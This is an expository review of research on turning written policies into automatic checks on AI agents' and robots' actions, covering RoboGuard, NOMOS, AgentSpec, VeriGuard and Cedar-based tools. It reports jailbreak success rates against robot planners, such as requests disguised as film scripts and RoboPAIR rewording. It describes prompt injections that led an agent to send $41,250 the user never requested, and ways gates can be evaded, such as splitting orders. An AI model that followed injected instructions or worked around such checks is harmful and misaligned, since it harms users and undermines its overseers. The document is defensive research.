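The instructions that RoboGuard gives the language model also contain translations that are too weak if read literally. To keep the robot out of region 1, they suggest `always(not goto(region_1))`. But the robot also drives when it receives a command to inspect an object or to map a region, and `goto` chooses its own route, so a trip to region 3 may pass through region 1. The formula forbids a command, while the rule is about a place. For rules against blocking a region, the instructions suggest:

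`always(goto(a) implies eventually(not goto(a)))`

A plan can send the robot to an emergency exit and then have it report back to the user while still standing in front of the exit. That plan satisfies this formula because reporting is not a `goto` command.

To test RoboGuard, Ravichandran and colleagues wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as planting a bomb or blocking an exit, and tried each in three kinds of simulated surroundings. Some attacks used RoboPAIR, a program that keeps rewording a request until the robot complies.

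| Attack | Succeeded without RoboGuard | Succeeded with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request disguised as a film script | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, told RoboGuard's decisions | not tested | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, also shown its formulas and map | not tested | 5.2% |

When the language model wrote the formulas without first reasoning step by step, the success rate of attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of office environments. On a physical wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests.

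These figures mainly show how often the formulas were too weak. To test whether they were also too strong, the researchers gave the robot ten harmless tasks, and it completed all of them with RoboGuard running. But most of the tasks, such as counting chairs or finding somewhere to sit, were far from breaking any rule.

A smaller test with other rules came closer to those limits. For a disaster-response robot, the researchers dropped the privacy rule and told RoboGuard not to obstruct first responders and to avoid hazardous areas. The harmless tasks now included checking whether anyone in the building was hurt, which a strict privacy rule might have blocked. For a robot on a construction site, they kept the rules on privacy and harm but dropped the hazardous-area rule because the robot has to enter such areas. Across both settings, RoboGuard let through one harmful action and blocked none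 of the harmless tasks. Changing a few sentences in the rules was enough to adapt it. However, the researchers tested only two kinds of harmful request in each setting, and the new rules clearly covered both.

RoboGuard checks the plan, and separate software drives the wheels. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robots that handle objects, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that making one layer safer doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe, because a valid plan can still lead to unsafe movements. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that their temporal logic may be unsuitable where the robot's physical dynamics are critical. Their formulas contain no speeds or stopping distances, so a rule such as "do not go to the person" can't specify how close the robot may pass.

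### A model and a program that agreed

An abstract model can predict a robot program's behaviour well if the model's designers work out how coarse it can be. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) models five robots that cross a floor on intersecting paths. Timed Rebeca is a language for describing programs that exchange messages over time, and its model checker explores every order in which the events can happen. Each robot jumps from one grid square to the next in the model, but moves smoothly in the corresponding ROS program.

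A coarse grid could hide a collision that happens between two squares. Trinh and colleagues therefore imposed three conditions, which their numbers satisfy as follows:

- A square must be narrower than the robot's length divided by √2, so that successive positions overlap. The robots are 0.4 metres long, which gives a limit of 0.283 metres, and the squares measure 0.255.
- A robot must stop for obstacles at a distance greater than the width of a square. The robots stop at 0.3 metres.
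- Crossing a square must take more than twice the time between laser scans. With a scan every 0.1 seconds, this limits the speed to 0.255 / 0.2 = 1.275 metres per second.

They then compared the model checker's verdict with five simulation runs of the program for each of six configurations:

| Configuration | Model checker | Failed simulation runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three with varied speeds | No collision possible | 0 of 15 |
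| Same speed for all, slower scans | Collision possible | 3 of 5 |
| Same speed and waiting time for all | Collision possible | 2 of 5 |
| One robot above the speed limit, slower scans | Collision possible | 5 of 5 |

The verdicts matched in all six. In the second and third rows, the robots meet all three conditions and can still collide, because robots with the same speed tend to reach a crossing together. The conditions make the model represent the program reliably, but the model checker is still needed to determine whether the program is safe. Simulation alone could easily have missed the problem, since a developer who ran the third configuration once would have had about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

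Some of this agreement was built in, because Trinh and colleagues wrote the model and the program by hand to use the same methods for finding paths and avoiding obstacles. They also revised the model when it behaved differently from the program, for example by making the grid finer. The simulation computes its own laser scans and moves the robots exactly as commanded, so wheels never slip. The results therefore show that the model matches the program, but a physical robot could still behave differently from both.

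The method also scales poorly. The five-robot configurations without collisions needed at most 20,554 states, while ten robots on a larger grid needed 434,615. When Trinh and colleagues added more robots or lengthened the paths, the model checker ran out of memory.

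## What goes wrong when a written policy is compiled into checks on an AI agent's actions?

RoboGuard writes new rules for each scene, but a company usually has one written policy for all customers. An airline's policy might forbid changes to basic economy flights, or require the customer's agreement before anyone alters a booking. An AI agent that handles the airline's customer service is a language model that calls tools, which are functions such as `cancel_reservation` that read or change the company's records. The simplest way to apply the policy is to put it in the agent's instructions and hope the model follows it. A stricter way is to add a gate that checks each tool call and either lets it run or blocks it.

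A customer can't argue their way past a gate that checks an agent's actions against rules. But someone must first compile the written policy into those rules, and the gate will enforce an absurd rule as strictly as a sensible one. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that uses a language model to do this, and counts the faulty rules it produced. The main tests use the airline and the online shop in τ²-bench, a public benchmark that supplies the written policies and has a language model play the customer.

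### From a clause to a blocked call

The compiler first splits the policy into clauses. A language model, Gemma 4 26B, reads each clause and proposes candidate rules. For each one it picks a condition from a fixed list and the tools to which the rule should apply. Ordinary code then checks the candidates, repairing some and rejecting others. Since the model's answers vary, it goes through the policy five times, and the compiler keeps only the candidates on which most of the runs agree. A finished rule looks like this:

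```
type:      FORBIDDEN
predicate: cabin_is_basic_economy
tools:     update_reservation_flights
clause:    "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

A FORBIDDEN rule blocks its tools while its predicate is true. The other type, PRECONDITION, blocks its tools until its predicate is true, so one such rule blocks `book_reservation` until `user_confirmed` is true.

PRECONDITION and FORBIDDEN rules differ most when a fact is missing. The gate collects facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent can't make `user_confirmed` true by claiming that the customer agreed. If the customer has said nothing about the booking, that predicate isn't true and the PRECONDITION rule blocks the call. `cabin_is_basic_economy` also isn't true when the gate has no information about the cabin, but it belongs to a FORBIDDEN rule, so the gate allows the call. The compiler therefore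 favours PRECONDITION rules for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

### Rules that cannot work

The shop's policy tells the agent to begin each conversation by authenticating the customer, which means finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The language model turned this into:

```
block when: user_not_authenticated
tools:      all
```

Suppose a customer gives an email address. The agent calls `find_user_id_by_email`, and the gate blocks the call because the customer isn't authenticated. The gate also blocks the only other tool that could authenticate them, `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, for the same reason. The customer can never become authenticated, so the agent can never use any tool. A human clerk would know that "first authenticate the customer" doesn't forbid authenticating the customer, but the rule has no exception for the tools that do it.

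The compiler fixes this with a table that lists, for each predicate, the tools that can change it in the required direction. It removes those tools from the rule's list. The repaired rule still applies to ten tools, including every one that changes an order, but no longer applies to the two lookups.

Yu and colleagues found this defect and four others that make a rule unworkable or absurd:

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Shop (53 candidates) | What the compiler does |
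|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Removes that tool |
| The rule demands confirmation for mere lookups | 5 | 0 | Keeps only tools that change data |
| The predicate needs an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 | Removes the tool, and the rule if no tool is left |
| No tool in the domain can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 | Rejects the rule |
| The rule covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 | Rejects the rule |
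| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) | |

In the candidates that failed, the model used real tool names but combined them incorrectly. For instance, the airline has no authentication tools, so a rule that blocks calls until the customer is authenticated would block them forever.

The counts overstate the number of different mistakes, because the model read each policy five times and could make the same mistake more than once. Five of the airline candidates attached the same insurance clause to a tool that lacks the necessary argument. Correct rules also appear repeatedly. For the airline, the compiler merged 42 duplicates and dropped three candidates for lack of a majority, leaving ten rules. For the shop, it merged 45 duplicates and dropped one candidate for the same reason, leaving five rules.

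Yu and colleagues tested the checks by compiling a separate pool of 69 airline and 46 shop candidates with different checks switched off. With all the checks on, every rule could work. With none, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules that the compiler produced could not work. One of those three shop rules was the authentication deadlock, which would have made every conversation with the shop useless. Switching off a single check did less damage, probably because some candidates have several defects and another check still catches them. Removing the check on arguments did the most, letting through three broken airline rules.

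Rules written by a stronger model also needed checking. When a frontier model compiled the airline policy, six of its 91 candidate rules relied on an argument that the tool they applied to doesn't have. Five of those six attached the insurance clause to the wrong tool, though not the same one the smaller model chose. One rule that survived compilation required authentication for all 14 tools. The airline's tools can't provide authentication, so the rule would have blocked every call, but the gate repeats some of the checks when it loads a rule file and dropped the rule then.

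These checks take little computation because they only compare names. They need the rule, the list of tools with their arguments, and two tables that a person prepares. But the deadlock check tests each rule separately, so it misses deadlocks between rules. If rule A blocks the tool that would satisfy rule B, and rule B blocks the tool that would satisfy rule A, both tools are permanently blocked even though neither rule is faulty alone. Yu and colleagues built such a pair from their own list of predicates, and the gate loaded it without reporting an error.

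### Rules that work but mean something else

In an earlier version of the compiler, the language model had more freedom in how it wrote rules, and in one domain some of the rules were reversed and blocked what the policy allowed. For example, if `user_confirmed` is put in a FORBIDDEN rule instead of a PRECONDITION rule, the gate lets the agent book flights before the customer confirms and blocks it from booking them afterward.

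In the current version, the model can only complete "block when" with a condition from the fixed list. The list sets the rule type and predicate for each condition, so the model no longer chooses the rule's direction. This helps with clauses that grant permission. The airline's policy lists the grounds on which a customer *may* cancel, such as having booked within the last 24 hours. The gate must instead block cancellation when none of these grounds applies, and the list includes a condition for that.

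Yu and colleagues report that reversed rules disappeared once they limited the rules to a fixed list of conditions. But a person has to write that list and the code that evaluates each condition, and the benchmark's three domains required 34 conditions. A clause can't become a rule if the list has no condition for it, and the model can still pick the wrong condition.

The basic economy rule passes every structural check but blocks more than its clause forbids. The tool `update_reservation_flights` can change both the flights and the cabin in a booking. Another clause of the policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights. Because the rule applies to the whole tool, it blocks these cabin changes too. In a sample of refusals, all 15 that came from this rule blocked attempts to change only the cabin, and the policy permitted at least four of those attempts.

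RoboGuard's formula for keeping a robot out of a region had the opposite fault. It forbade one command, but the robot could enter the region in other ways. In both cases, the written policy and the list of commands group the possible actions differently. A more careful rule for the airline would have to check the call's arguments to see whether the flights stay the same.

Yu and colleagues made the same mistake in the reference rules they wrote by hand to measure violations, attaching the same predicate to the same tool. Comparing the compiled rules with the reference rules therefore could not reveal the problem.

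### How much does one "yes" cover?

The reference sets contain 16 rules for the airline and 11 for the shop. Yu and colleagues applied them to recorded conversations, with and without the gate, and counted how many data-changing calls broke a rule. The result depends heavily on how one clause is interpreted. Both policies require the agent to list the details of an action and obtain an explicit "yes" before changing the database. If the agent proposes to cancel two bookings and the customer replies "yes", that answer could cover both cancellations, or the agent could have to ask again before the second. The gate and the reference rules use the stricter reading, in which each action needs its own confirmation.

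| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, one "yes" per action | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline, one "yes" per batch | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Shop, one "yes" per action | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Shop, one "yes" per batch | 13.6% | 5.3% |

The gate reduces violations whether the policy is read strictly, with each action needing its own "yes", or leniently. For the airline, it reduces them 26-fold on the strict reading and 14-fold on the lenient one. About 104 of the 234 airline violations without the gate count only on the strict reading. The mistaken basic economy rule has a much smaller effect. Ten of the 234 were cabin changes that broke no other rule, and excluding them would lower the violation rate without the gate to 63.5%.

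Yu and colleagues think the wording of the shop's policy supports the strict reading. The phrase "any action that updates the database" does suggest one confirmation for each action. But the people who wrote it may never have considered a customer who approves several actions at once. If so, compiling the policy settled a question that they had left open.

The strict reading can also block something that the customer has clearly approved. In one conversation, the customer agreed to a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a formatting error in the data. The agent retried the same booking, and the gate blocked it because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. Instead of asking the customer to confirm again, the agent apologised and transferred them to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the block, arguing that an agent that keeps retrying can drift from what the customer approved.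 A gate could guard against that drift and still allow an identical retry by comparing the new call with the approved one.

The percentages cover only calls that ran. In the airline tests, the agent made 353 changes without the gate and 116 with it, and the gate blocked 226 attempts. The gate did not significantly change the agent's success rate on a single attempt, which went from 39.2% to 47.6% for the airline and from 52.4% to 50.2% for the shop. With the gate, the airline agent was significantly more likely to succeed on all of several attempts at the same task.

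However, success in the airline tests is weak evidence that the gate lets necessary work through. When Yu and colleagues repeated the tests with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, success rose from 22.8% to 46.8% (117 of 250 conversations). The agent made only 28 changes in all 250 conversations, so at least 89 of the successes involved no changes. The benchmark mainly compares the final state of the database with the correct one. In many of these tasks, the customer evidently asks for something the agent should refuse, so an agent with a gate that blocked everything would pass them.

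Most of the remaining violations came from rules that were missing or covered too few tools. All three airline violations concerned baggage charges. In the shop, 21 of the 40 violations fell under two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules, one limiting where refunds may go and the other barring customers from exchanging an item for the same item. Another 14 broke the confirmation clause, mainly because the compiled rule did not cover `modify_user_address`. The last five broke a requirement to look up the order first, which also had no compiled rule.

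The compiler proposed rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the shop policy's twelve. If a clause is missing from both the compiled rules and the reference rules used for measurement, the gate doesn't enforce it and the measurement doesn't count its violations. An audit found two such clauses, about refunds and exchanges. Adding them to the reference rules raised the shop's measured violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%.

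### A repair that blocked most of the work

A broken rule can also block nothing, which is harder to notice. Yu and colleagues found several such rules when they moved to AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings, one of which is the office chat system Slack.

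For Slack, the compiler produced a rule with the predicate `recipient_unknown`, which checks the argument `recipient`. It attached the rule to tools for posting in channels and adding people to them, but those tools have no `recipient` argument. This version of the gate treats a FORBIDDEN predicate as false when its argument is missing, so the rule never blocked these tools. With the rule inactive, 15 of 105 attacks on the Slack agent succeeded. In the airline tests, the same kind of mismatch would have blocked the tool permanently, so one defect can make a rule too weak or too strong, depending on how the gate treats a missing argument.

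Yu and colleagues added a check that finds such rules by comparing argument names and repairs them by switching to a broader predicate, `target_not_user_named`. This predicate is true unless the user has named the person, channel or address that the call would affect. Successful attacks fell to zero, but when nobody was attacking, the agent completed only 14.3% of its tasks, compared with 57.1% before the repair and 90.5% without any gate.

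Much of the normal work in an office chat looks like an attack. If a user asks for a summary of an article that a colleague posted, the agent has to open a link the user never mentioned. An attacker's link also reaches the agent through a message it reads. A rule that checks only whether the user named the target treats both links alike. To tell them apart, the gate would need to check something else, such as whether the target already appears in the company's own records. Yu and colleagues have not tested whether that would let attackers back in.

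The gate reduced task completion much less in settings where users normally name the target themselves. The completion rate fell by 5 percentage points in travel and 8.3 in banking, compared with 22.5 in a setting with email, calendars and files. However, the low figure for travel comes partly from a rule that is too weak. The policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants, but the compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change. One user had asked for an email, so the gate let an attacker's calendar event through. In another compilation of the same policy, the same model used a predicate that would have blocked the event.

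### Checking rules by example

NOMOS restricts what the language model can write, which makes the result easy to check. Other systems let a model write program code, so they need other ways to find mistakes.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language in which each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. The conditions are ordinary Python functions. People can write the rules by hand, but Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model generate rules, which they tested on dangerous situations the model had not seen. The generated rules caught 87% of risky program code and prevented 5 of 8 traffic violations by a simulated car.

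The paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for the rules on a simulated household robot. By the usual definitions, nearly everything the rules blocked was dangerous, but they missed almost three in ten dangerous cases. But elsewhere the paper gives 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases that the rules stopped, which would be the recall, so the figures don't show how often the rules were too weak.

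Some of the generated rules didn't match the requirements they came from. A rule about putting down lighted candles in the wrong place didn't check whether the robot was holding a lighted candle. A rule meant to limit the car's speed in fog or rain applied only in the fast lane. A vague instruction not to pour liquids where this could cause harm became a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. When writing rules against code that deletes important files, the model tended to protect only the files named in its examples. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise requirements. These would help with the pouring rule, but the speed requirement was already precise.

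Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, use examples to correct the code that checks an agent's actions before anyone relies on it. A language model first finds the policy passages that apply to each tool and invents examples of requests that comply with or violate them. The system turns these examples into tests. A model then writes a guard function for each tool and revises it until the function passes the tests or the model runs out of attempts.

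Zwerdling and colleagues then ran the finished guards on 61 tests they had written for an airline policy. The best guards passed 82% on average when policy passages were assigned to tools by hand, and 75% when GPT-4o, which found 77% of the relevant passages, assigned them. The guards failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones, mainly because faulty code crashed before it could approve anything. A crash counts as a refusal, so it looks like a success on a forbidden request.

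The invented examples can repeat a misreading of the policy. If a model wrongly applies the basic economy clause to changes of cabin, it may invent an example in which a cabin upgrade is forbidden, and the system will then revise the guard until it blocks the upgrade. Zwerdling and colleagues let a human expert review the examples, which are easier to judge than code.

In simulated conversations, the guards raised the agent's success rate from 45.0% to 68.5%. The customer asks for something that violates the policy in all 22 tasks, so this result is little evidence of whether the guards block legitimate requests. Accounts differ on whether the guards have access to the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes them as having no access, which would make it impossible for them to check whether the customer said "yes", but Zwerdling and colleagues list the conversation among the guards' inputs.

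A guard that runs before a tool call also can't detect when the agent fails to make a call the policy requires. *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses this by compiling the policy into a graph of steps and guiding the agent through the remaining ones.

### Proving code against a contract

A proof covers every possible input, including those that were never tested. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a function that allows or denies an action, along with a contract stating what must be true before the function runs and what will be true afterwards. A program called Nagini then tries to prove that the function satisfies the contract. If the proof fails, the model revises its work.

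The proof checks a function against a contract, but a language model derived both from the same policy sentence. If both wrongly forbid cabin upgrades, the proof still succeeds. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a user checking that the contract matches their intentions. The system can ask the user about ambiguities, but when no user is available, it chooses the most plausible reading itself.

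Errors can also enter when the gate runs, because the function needs inputs such as a list of recipients, and another language model extracts them from the agent's text. In an example from the system's own instructions, the text asks for an email to one person's address and to a second person identified only by name. The expected output contains an email address for both, although the second address appears nowhere in the text. If the policy forbids emails to addresses outside the company, the function would correctly apply that rule to an address the model had guessed.

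In tests with four kinds of attack, none succeeded against the complete VeriGuard system or against a simpler check in which a language model judged whether each action complied with the policy. But when the agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 63.3% of its tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the simpler check. When Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of VeriGuard one by one, the success rate of attacks reached zero before they added the proof. The proof may still matter for inputs that the benchmark doesn't include.

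### Setting limits before writing the policy

Two other systems use Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing rules about who may do what. Cedar's tools can compare two policies across all possible requests and produce a request on which they differ. But Cedar keeps no record of earlier events, so a separate program has to supply facts such as whether a customer has already confirmed.

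In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used one language model to write Cedar rules and others to judge whether the rules matched the original text. Cedar's tools checked for syntax errors, contradictions between rules, and rules that could never have any effect. The researchers applied this method to an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. Earlier researchers had written the policy and coded 23 of its rules by hand.

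Mondl and colleagues also replayed 300 recorded runs in which the agent had broken none of those 23 rules. Their Cedar policy would have blocked 167 of them, which they take as evidence that it covers more of the 88 rules. That may be right, since the rules that were triggered most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before changing a record. But the policy blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, only one fewer than a ban on all changes would have blocked. By subtraction, it also blocked 82 of the other 214 runs, in which the agent changed nothing. Mondl and colleagues did not test whether an agent could still do its job under this policy, so some of the extra blocking may come from rules that are too strict.

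*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tests for both kinds of error by fixing two limits before a model writes the policy. The policy must allow every request in the *floor* and no request outside the *ceiling*. In the paper's example, a musician shares an album online. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. The floor for band members contains their downloads of tracks that are not under embargo. The ceiling contains only downloads of those tracks by band members or the producer.

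If a policy fails a floor, the minimum it must allow, it is too strict, and the system prompts the model to loosen it. If it exceeds a ceiling, the most it may allow, it is too permissive, and the model has to tighten it. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy, Cedar's tools generated a request that the altered policy wrongly allowed, in which the producer downloads a track under embargo.

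The system calculates the floors and ceilings from small formal statements, each expressing one sentence of the requirements. A reviewer must approve each statement, and is also asked to approve the vocabulary, because mistakes in it can't be detected later. Suppose only the people who made an album should be able to download it, but the vocabulary just gives users roles such as "band member". The download rule then admits members of any band. If the vocabulary instead links each album to a band and each band to its members, the rule can admit only the people who made the album. No comparison of policies can detect the mistake in the role-based vocabulary, because every policy, floor and ceiling uses the same vocabulary.

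A test on the requirements for a medical records system shows how much a policy's vocabulary matters. When a model wrote the vocabulary and the policy directly, it used broad actions and generic resources. This vocabulary could express 189 of the 208 test requests, compared with 181 for AutoCedar's. But the direct policy decided only 51 of its 189 requests correctly, while AutoCedar's policy decided 179 of its 181 correctly.

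In another test, Vatsa and colleagues supplied the vocabulary and compared the results with 200 known correct policies. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the right requests in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. In the other 19 cases, the policy satisfied its floors and ceilings, but at least one of these was wrong. In 16 cases, a floor required the policy to allow something that the correct policy denies. In two, a ceiling excluded something that the correct policy allows, and one case had both faults. The reviewer can be a person or a language model, and Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested how many of these mistakes a person would catch.

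## Which parts of a prohibition cannot become an automatic check, and what happens to them?

The gates that check an AI agent's tool calls can use only what has happened so far in a conversation. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations always show after finitely many steps. If part of a prohibition is not a safety property, somebody has to change it or enforce it another way.

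### What a monitor can know

Schneider's monitor checks a program step by step and stops it if the next step would break the rule. It has access only to the current run, so it can enforce only rules that each run meets or breaks by itself. It cannot enforce secrecy, which depends on what else the program could have printed, as with the program that printed its secret bit.

The monitor also can't base its decisions on what the program will do later. Suppose the rule is that no customer may pay for a service without receiving it. A customer who has paid may get the service a minute later, but the program could also crash before then. A monitor that can only stop the program therefore has to stop it before the payment.

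Finally, the monitor must reject a bad run at some definite step, which rules out liveness properties such as "everyone waiting for the printer eventually gets it". Adding a 60-second deadline makes this a safety property, but monitors can't enforce all safety properties. A monitor can't stop time from passing, and stopping the program after 59 seconds doesn't free the printer. Basin (2012) therefore refines Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

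If a rule is out of reach, engineers can enforce a stricter one that implies it. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send any message after it has read a file:

```
before each action:
    if action is Send and file_read: stop the program
    if action is FileRead: file_read = true
```

This keeps the contents of files out of messages, and the monitor needs to store only one bit. But it also stops an assistant from emailing a colleague about a meeting after reading the canteen menu. Schneider notes that a stricter rule can have serious drawbacks of this kind, and that the most extreme rule allows no runs at all.

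A monitor that can hold actions back and release them later can enforce more requirements. In the payment example, it could queue the payment, let the program continue, and release the money once the service arrives. This works only if the seller delivers before being paid. Otherwise, the payment stays in the queue and the service never arrives. The monitor still observes only one run at a time, so it can't enforce secrecy exactly either.

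### Missing facts, spoken words and judgement

Many rules that are safety properties in principle still can't become an automatic check, sometimes because the gate lacks the relevant fact. If an airline's insurance covers cancellations only for illness, a gate can check whether the customer claimed to be ill, but not whether the claim is true. Similarly, the light curtain couldn't detect whether a person was inside the robot cell.

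In other cases, the harm lies in what the agent tells someone. The gate built by Yu and colleagues checks only tool calls, so it cannot enforce a rule about what the agent may say. Some of the few attacks that succeeded against it needed no tool call, because the attacker only wanted the agent to give the user a certain answer.

The rule may also contain a word that requires judgement, such as "fair" or "necessary", and even a rule that seems precise can depend on one. The airline policy used in Yu and colleagues' tests tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. It is unclear whether a customer who writes "This delay cost me a night in a hotel, what are you going to do about it?" has explicitly asked.

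### How much is left over

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) estimated how many requirements ordinary program code can enforce. They started with 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of AI agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no rules, and 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven contained rules precise enough to check.

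They then sorted the requirements in three policies, two from these benchmarks and one they generated for a medical benchmark:

| Policy | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 |
| Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 |
| All three | 93 of 126 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool's arguments or showing the user a fixed confirmation dialogue. The other five required the program to track the order of actions or the flow of information. The requirements that code could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, made-up information, the order of its questions, and words that take common sense to interpret.

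The share depends heavily on the policy, and the medical policy, which had the lowest share, is also the least realistic. Language models wrote it, and it appears to be the same 88-rule policy that Mondl and colleagues translated into Cedar. Its 34 enforceable rules include ten that Hong and colleagues didn't implement because they lacked the necessary medical knowledge, such as which dosage units are right for which drug. The count also gives every requirement the same weight, so a rule about tone counts as much as one about patient identity.

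Hong and colleagues next tested how often agents broke the enforceable rules when the policy was only in their instructions:

| Setting | Agent | Runs that broke a rule | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
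| Medical records, hostile users | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

The rate reached 78% when hostile users interacted with a medical agent that wrote its own web requests instead of calling purpose-built tools. Newer models would probably do better, just as GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o.

The guardrails did not reduce the number of completed tasks, and the improvements in the car and medical settings were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with an explanation lets the agent try again, whereas without one it would finish with the wrong result.

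With the guardrails on, the measured violation rate is always zero, because the same code blocks violations and counts them. If a guardrail misses part of what its written rule forbids, the test misses it too. The figures therefore measure how often agents broke the coded rules, which may differ from the written ones.

### Narrowing the rule

One way to deal with a rule that code can't enforce is to replace it with one that code can. For the rule on compensation, Hong and colleagues suggest that the gate could block the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly "compensation".

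This version is too strong, because a customer who writes "I want my money back for the delay" gets nothing. It is also too weak, because the original rule forbids the agent to make the offer, while the new one only blocks a tool. The agent could write "If you would like a voucher, please reply with the word compensation", and the customer's reply would unlock the tool. Hong and colleagues openly present the replacement as a trade-off between cost and remaining risk. The replacement becomes dangerous if the policy's writers don't know about it and assume that the gate enforces the rule as they wrote it.

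Some replacements make the rule stricter instead and take more resources to enforce. For example, if an agent must ask for the customer's details before asking about the trip, engineers can split the work between two agents and start the second only when the first has finished.

In Yu and colleagues' gate for a bank, the code enforces a narrower rule than the written policy, which forbids any change that the user did not request. The code treats a payment as requested if the user named the recipient or has paid them before. It treats any other change as requested if the user's messages contain a word such as "update" or "pay", or ask the agent to act on a document. The code can therefore allow a change that the user did not request because they asked for a different one.

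Yu and colleagues attacked this gate by hiding instructions in material the agent read. In 11 of 140 attacked runs with Llama 3.3 70B, the agent followed the attacker's orders and sent a total of $41,250 to people the user had paid before. Of this, $40,000 went out in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. The benchmark still recorded no successful attacks, because none of the money reached the attacker's account.

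### Giving the decision to a person

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes deciding openly where each requirement belongs. The example is an agent that compares suppliers' quotes and drafts purchase orders for a company. Koch sorts five requirements by how well a check during operation can enforce them:

| Requirement | Suitability for an automatic check | Main means of enforcement |
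|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders | High | Check against a list before the agent creates an order |
| Purchases above €5,000 need human approval | High | Block the purchase until someone approves it |
| The agent may access only systems necessary for procurement | High to medium | Limited credentials, plus checks on each tool |
| Every change must be attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Logging during the run, review afterwards |
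| Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Design of the ranking, audits, human review of exceptions |

Koch's method requires an engineer to write down, for each rule, the actor, the action and its object, the precondition, the check's result, the evidence it leaves, and who is responsible for it. For the first requirement, the precondition is that the vendor is on the approved list. For the last requirement, nobody can fill in the precondition, because no fact in the company's records settles whether a ranking is fair. Koch makes human review the default for decisions that are ambiguous or have serious consequences.

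Koch rates the third requirement as fairly easy to enforce, even though it contains the word "necessary", which also needs judgement. An automatic check can enforce it because someone decides in advance which systems the agent needs, and the check only compares each request with that decision. If the decision was wrong, or the agent's work later changes, the check will still enforce the original decision.

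Even the precise €5,000 rule has a gap if the gate checks each order separately. An agent could split a €9,000 purchase into two orders of €4,500, and neither would need approval. To catch this, the gate has to add up related orders, and somebody has to define "related". Koch warns more generally that a series of harmless-looking steps can together produce an unacceptable result.

Human review also takes time, and Koch expects people to bypass controls that make a system too awkward to use. The procurement agent is an invented example, so it provides no evidence of how many decisions would reach a person or how well people would make them.

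### Letting a language model read the rule

A third option is to give the written policy to another language model and have it judge each action. Yu and colleagues tried this while checking the rules they had written by hand to measure violations. They selected 160 calls that changed data and showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 the conversation up to each call, along with the policy clauses that their rules covered. The model and the rules disagreed on 77 calls. Yu and colleagues then compared the disputed facts with the records:

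| Explanation | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| The model was wrong about something the record settles | 30 |
| The model and the rules interpreted the policy differently | 43 |
| The rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

Many of the model's errors were simple. It objected to seven cabin changes on the grounds that part of the trip had been flown, although every flight was still in the future. It also treated four bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. Code that reads the right dates doesn't make these mistakes. However, the sample deliberately included many violations, so 30 errors in 160 calls is not the model's error rate in ordinary use.

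Of the 43 differences in interpretation, 24 concerned how many actions one "yes" covers. The other 19 concerned the requirement that the agent list an action's details before asking for confirmation. Yu and colleagues had left this requirement out of their rules because a program can't easily check it. In these 19 cases, the model was at least trying to apply a part of the policy that the rules omitted, so calling them differences in interpretation somewhat understates the gap in the rules.

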